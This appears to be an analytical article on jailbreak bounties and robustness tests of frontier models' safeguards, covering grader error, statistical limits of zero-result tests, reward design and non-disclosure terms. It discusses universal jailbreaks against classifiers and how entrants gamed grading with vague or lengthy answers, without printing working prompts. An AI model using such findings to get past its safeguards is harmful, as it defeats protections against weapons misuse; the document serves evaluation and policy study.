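The biology result is uncertain because of the automatic grading. An answer counted as a success only if three graders, all built on a small OpenAI model, agreed that it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful points in a rubric. Timm and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology.

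At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would get credit for about 48, short of the 54 it needed. The error rate probably varies between attacks, since the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. None of the ten counted as universal on Grok 4.5, perhaps partly because the graders were more likely to miss its answers. Across all domains, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be expected to reach 75% after grading. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely too low than too high.

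### What the dollar figures measure

The cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They indicate how hard it is to find a jailbreak with this method, not what one would sell for. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers calculated a statistical lower limit on the cost, because they couldn't determine the true cost from a search that found nothing.

If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 334, at the 95% upper limit. Grok's rate was 6.3%, about 21 times that limit. The gap in cost is much larger, about 245-fold, but some of it probably comes from the price of running each attack on different models, so the cost ratio doesn't measure relative robustness. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the order of the models.

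The attacks were also basic. The researchers left out methods that repeatedly query the model and adapt to its replies, which they consider especially effective against the strongest safeguards. Bounty entrants routinely adapt this way, so FAR.AI's zeros do not show that Fable 5 has no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI says that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added a classifier in response to Amazon's report. Even without the classifier, a bypass as narrow as Amazon's would not have counted, because it would not have worked on three-quarters of the cyber requests.

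Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But they cite newer research in which the loss of quality that Anthropic relied on when it released Opus 4 disappears as models become more capable.

### Bounties and the gap between developers

It is unclear whether the bounties explain the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models resisted jailbreaking, both pay for universal jailbreaks, but they also spent more than a year building layered defences, hired specialist red-teamers and worked with UK AISI. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to this long period of testing and repair, and did not examine bounties separately. Knowing whether Google and SpaceXAI pay for universal jailbreaks would not settle the question, because companies that invest heavily in safeguards may also be more willing to run a bounty. Isolating the effect of a bounty would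 require comparing developers with similar defences, or following one developer's robustness before and after a bounty while little else changed.

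## What hours, prizes and secrecy allow outsiders to conclude

Anthropic has published hours or results for most of its bounties, and OpenAI has published neither for any of its rounds. The table lists what each company has disclosed.

| Bounty and dates | Guarded model | Questions | Top reward | Total paid | Hours | Outcome | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited test, two months in 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten | $15,000 | About $95,000 | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | No universal jailbreak | Yes |
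| Anthropic, public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Eight | $20,000 | $55,000 | About 3,700, or over 10,000 with casual visitors | Four full passes, one universal | Yes |
| Anthropic, invited bounty, to 18 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unpublished | $25,000 | Unpublished | Unpublished | A few potentially effective jailbreaks, counted together with other testing | In part |
| Anthropic, campaigns on four classifier systems, dates unpublished | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 | Eight | $25,000 to $35,000 | Unpublished | 1,736 on the last system | 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, at least five universal at half detail | Yes |
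| Anthropic, standing programme, from 22 May 2025 | Opus 4, then later models | Eight in 2026 | $35,000 in the public rules | Unpublished | Unpublished | No separate count | In part |
| Anthropic, bounty before the launch of 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Over 1,000 | No universal jailbreak | In part |
| OpenAI, from 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |
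| OpenAI, from 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |
| OpenAI, 28 April to 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five | $25,000, then $50,000 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |
| OpenAI, from 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Unpublished | $50,000 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |

Adding the rows would not give a valid total. The campaigns on four classifier systems probably overlap with the May 2025 bounty and the standing programme, since the guarded models match.

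### How much a zero result can rule out

The 2024 test produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. Suppose that every hour of work has the same small chance r of producing one, whoever does the work and whatever came before. The chance of finding none in H hours is then e^(−rH). The highest rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

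e^(−rH) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/H ≈ 3/H

For 4,720 hours, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. Sharma and colleagues give a range for the hours, and the limit is one per 1,080 hours at the low end and one per 2,470 at the high end. The same formula applies to the other tests that found nothing.

| Test without a universal jailbreak | Hours | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
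| Invited test, 2024 | 4,720 | One per 1,570 hours |
| Probe and classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | One per 580 hours |
| Bounty on Claude Fable 5 | Over 1,000 | One per 330 hours |

The newer systems have looser limits because people spent less time on them, which does not show that they are weaker. But even the tightest limit is modest. Twenty people working full time would work 1,570 hours in about two weeks, so the 2024 result does not rule out a safeguard that a team of that size would usually break within a month.

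Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours of testing is also compatible with the result of the public challenge. There, the 339 people who got past the first question found one in about 3,700 hours. If that were the true rate for both tests, there would still be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

### Why the hours are not alike

The calculation treats an hour from a newcomer as equal to an hour from an expert. If only nine of the 183 active entrants in 2024, about 5%, could ever have found a universal jailbreak, those nine worked about 230 hours between them at the average of 26 hours each. The limit for people like them would then be one jailbreak per 77 hours, or two weeks' work for one person, compared with nine months for the whole group.

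Later results make this possibility hard to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues write that the people who found the four universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's paired filters reported spending an average of 27 hours each. That average excludes entrants who failed, but it shows that some could find a universal jailbreak in less than a week, against a system that refused far less ordinary traffic than the 2024 prototype.

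The hours also depend on each other, because a person's fortieth hour builds on the previous 39. In the extreme case where a universal jailbreak always took one person exactly 30 hours to develop, 183 people working 26 hours each would find none, but with four more hours each, all 183 would find one. Entrants also tend to start with the same published tricks. If nine-tenths of the 2024 hours went into ideas that someone else had already tried, only 472 hours count, and the limit loosens to one jailbreak per 160 hours.

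Some of the errors make the safeguards look weaker than they are, because the 2024 entrants had feedback and a description of the system that an ordinary attacker would lack.

The tests also differed in how much feedback they gave and how quickly. In the invited test in 2024, Anthropic received 113 reports and for most of the programme allowed one retry on each, so entrants can't have had much more than 200 verdicts in total over two months. In the public challenge in February 2025, an automatic grader gave immediate verdicts as often as people asked, so someone with a promising method could test one small change after another within minutes. An hour in the public challenge may therefore have been as useful as several in the invited test, at least for people who were already close to succeeding.

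The reported result also depends on when the challenge closes. Anthropic could say that its public system held for five days because it had scheduled seven. With the same classifiers, it would have reported no full pass in a five-day challenge and might have reported eight or nine in a ten-day one. Statisticians call this censoring. For people still trying when a test stops, it shows only that they needed more time than they had.

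For OpenAI's rounds, with no published hours, nobody outside can do even the crude calculation.

### What an hour of work earned

Anthropic paid about $20 per hour in 2024 ($95,000 over an estimated 4,720 hours), or between $13 and $29 depending on the estimate of hours. In February 2025 it paid about $15 per hour worked by the 339 people who passed a question, or no more than $5.50 per hour if the time spent by casual visitors is included.

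The money behind these averages was distributed very differently in the two challenges. The 2024 money was paid in small amounts. Excluding survey payments, it comes to about $1,080 for each of the 85 reports that Sharma and colleagues counted, or $500 per active entrant. In February, four entries won all the money, and the other 335 participants earned nothing. The winning entries took roughly 50 hours each on average, so the winners earned about $275 an hour.

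An experienced security tester can earn far more than $20 an hour from ordinary work. Those who joined either expected to earn more than the average or cared about something other than money, and some of the best testers may have stayed away. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating an unclaimed prize as a minimum price for a jailbreak. That would be roughly right if anyone could enter and everyone could see whether the prize had been claimed. A developer could then raise the reward until somebody claimed it, and the winning amount would indicate what a jailbreak costs to find. OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, which looks like a step in such a process, but testers had to apply to enter and OpenAI did not say whether anyone had claimed the lower amount.

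### Paying the first winner or every finder

OpenAI's 2025 rounds offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak, as did its GPT-5.5 round under the original rules. Suppose ten equally skilled people enter and each has a 20% chance of finding one before the round ends. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so each can expect $25,000 × 0.89 ÷ 10, about $2,230. If OpenAI paid every finder $25,000, each entrant could expect $5,000. With 100 entrants, the expected amount falls to $250 each if only the first finder is paid, but stays at $5,000 if every finder is paid.

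A first-winner prize is cheap for the developer and encourages people to work fast. It also conflicts with the developer's interest in attracting many participants, because each new entrant lowers the others' chance of winning. In the ten-person example, the group finds two jailbreaks on average, but only one person has a reason to report, since the second finder loses no prize money by withholding the method.

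Anthropic's standing programme pays for each novel universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on detail and accuracy. Entrants still compete to report a given method first, but someone who finds a different method is also paid. The scale also gives people a reason to submit partial jailbreaks, which partly answers Willison's (2025) objection about them.

Any payment scale steers entrants towards whatever earns the most with the least work, though. In 2024 an answer with half the detail earned as much as one with full detail, and entrants responded with vague rewordings and very long answers. Anthropic later added 5% to the reward for each further answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. Each such answer adds $1,000 to a $20,000 award, which justifies several hours of work, but only $100 to a $2,000 award. The bonus encourages people who already have a broad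 jailbreak to improve it and gives others little incentive, which is presumably what Anthropic wanted.

Paying for partial results also means grading more of them, and bad reports have overwhelmed some bounty programmes. The open-source project curl ended its programme in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable submissions, many AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Anthropic and OpenAI limit this risk by vetting applicants.

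### Why the top rewards went up

Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000 in the public rules of March 2026, though a company risk report a month earlier put it at $45,000. OpenAI's rose from $25,000 to $50,000. These increases could be a sign that the safeguards had become harder to break.

Harder targets probably explain part of the rise in Anthropic's rewards, but the company said it raised them to direct more effort towards universal jailbreaks. The increase may not have kept up with the difficulty. A $25,000 reward for the 27 hours that entrants reported on the paired filters works out at about $930 an hour. The one universal jailbreak that entrants found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours, so matching that rate would have required a reward of about $93,000. One jailbreak is thin evidence, but on these figures a person paid by results would have preferred the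 older, easier paired filters.

The GPT-5.5 round is the most informative of OpenAI's challenges because the company doubled the reward partway through, for the remaining 18 days. The model and its dangers had presumably changed little since April, which suggests OpenAI wanted to attract or keep entrants. But it may simply have wanted to offer the same prize for GPT-5.5 and the newly released GPT-5.6.

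Competition for skilled people has grown since then. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prize money in October 2026 for jailbreaking leading companies' models, six times OpenAI's top biology prize. OpenAI's bug bounty for its ordinary software also competes with its biology challenge for people who can do either job. In early November, OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for serious software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Help Net Security, 2026) puts the highest possible payment for a security flaw at more than three times the biology prize. In an example that Clubic cites from OpenAI, a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account would earn $51,577 with bonuses, up from $6,500 and slightly more than the prize for getting every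 biology question answered.

The size of a bounty depends not only on the stakes but also on how many people can do the work and what else they could earn, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company thinks the flaw is.

Larger rewards may not bring in much more work. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses HackerOne data to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to price. The median elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% higher reward brings 1% to 2% more reports. At that rate, doubling a prize brings 7% to 15% more. These estimates may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the data cover ordinary software flaws and a higher prize could attract more skilled people without attracting many more people.

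In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls faster than rewards can reasonably rise. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy finds remain. Anthropic's repeated campaigns on new classifiers fit this pattern better than a single prize that stays open for years. In a standing programme, a year with few finds may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the best researchers have gone elsewhere.

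Sridhar and Ng's result implies that many researchers work for things besides cash, such as reputation and the chance to learn. A confidentiality agreement removes much of the benefit to reputation, since winners can't show anyone their method. Secrecy therefore probably deters some skilled researchers, or forces companies to pay more to attract them.

### What entrants may say

Both companies make entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Neither has published the agreement itself, but their public rules describe what it covers.

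| | Anthropic's standing programme | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round |
|---|---|---|
| What entrants may disclose | That the programme exists and that they take part | Nothing listed |
| What they may not disclose | Jailbreaks, including fixed ones, the questions, the classifiers, the models and other entrants' names | All prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Exceptions | With Anthropic's express permission | None stated |
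| Expiry date | None stated | None stated |

The two sets of terms are similar in practice. Anthropic's are more explicit and at least allow exceptions with the company's permission. They are also one-sided, because Anthropic may publish entrants' data indefinitely. It has used that right responsibly so far, describing types of attack and leaving out working prompts, but it chooses what outsiders learn and when. It disclosed the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in its paired filters in a paper that introduced their replacement.

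Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 was more open. Anthropic let anyone join, named the winners and asked participants to follow its Responsible Disclosure Policy.

### The security case for silence

Security researchers commonly give a software company a deadline to fix a flaw, often 90 days, and publish the flaw once it is fixed or the deadline passes. Publishing a flaw after it is fixed does little harm to users who have installed the update. Anthropic's ban on describing even fixed jailbreaks looks excessive by that standard.

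The ban on disclosing jailbreaks has some justification. A developer rarely removes the weakness behind a jailbreak. It usually trains a classifier to recognise one method and its close variants, and a clever reader of the original report may find a more distant variant that still works. Anthropic has said that many of the jailbreaks it knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a description of a fixed one can help readers find others. A method that no longer works on Claude may also work on another company's model, whose developer has never heard of it.

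The questions also need to be kept secret, because they could help someone build a weapon and because future entrants who had seen them could prepare answers that satisfy the grader. These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret forever, however. A particular method becomes less dangerous as models and filters change, and a rule with no expiry date would restrict a jailbreak of a retired classifier as strictly as one that works today.

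### The case for independent disclosure

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research, because the rules that forbid misuse also forbid testing for it. Researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They think company access programmes don't solve this, because the company picks the researchers and may favour those who suit it. They ask developers to promise good-faith researchers legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection from account bans.

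The bounties provide something like the technical protection, but only for people a company has accepted. Anthropic lets its entrants attack a model but does not give them the right to publish what they find, and for an academic, publishing is the point of the work. Someone who declines the agreement can still publish, but gives up free access and payment and may lose their account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of problems and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. It particularly emphasises jailbreaks that transfer between developers' models.

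The bounty terms are hardest to defend when a jailbreak also works on other developers' models. An entrant who discovers that a jailbreak of Claude works on a rival's model needs Anthropic's permission to tell the rival, because Anthropic's rules forbid disclosure outside the programme and make no exception for other developers. The strongest reason for keeping the method from the public is that it may still work on other models, but that is also a reason to tell their developers quickly. The companies could exchange such reports in confidence, and perhaps they do, but the published rules do not provide for it.

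Confidentiality also makes it hard for entrants to dispute Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic grades reports at its sole discretion, and someone who thinks it graded a serious jailbreak as trivial, or that a fix doesn't work, can't show the evidence to an outside expert without permission. Adam Gleave and his co-authors, writing after both papers, raised the same problem of disputed severity. The common scale that Anthropic has helped to draft for cyber jailbreaks partly addresses this, but it is less useful if only the developer and the person who signed the agreement can see the jailbreak being rated.

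### Reading a silence

How much an outsider should infer when a company publishes nothing depends on what the company would have done with each possible result. Suppose a developer publishes the results of 90% of its bounties when the safeguards hold and 30% when they break. An outsider who initially thinks a break is as likely as not should, on hearing nothing, raise that estimate from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. If the developer never publishes results, its silence is uninformative and the estimate should stay at 50%.

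OpenAI seems to withhold its results whether they are good or bad, since it would be odd if every one of its rounds had gone badly. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that someone broke the safeguards, and no evidence that they held. OpenAI still cites its internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than its predecessors. Readers can't tell how much of that testing came from the bounty, or what the bounty found.

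The companies could disclose much more without describing any attack. Outsiders could repeat the calculations above if they knew the number of active entrants, their estimated hours, how many questions each report answered, the time to each fix and the number of weaknesses still open. Announcing each round's start and end dates beforehand, with a promise to publish the count whatever it is, would remove the suspicion that a company reports only its good results. A developer could also let entrants publish redacted accounts of their methods after a year or two, unless an independent reviewer found that the weakness was still open in some company's model. Entrants would then get some of the credit they are denied under the present terms.
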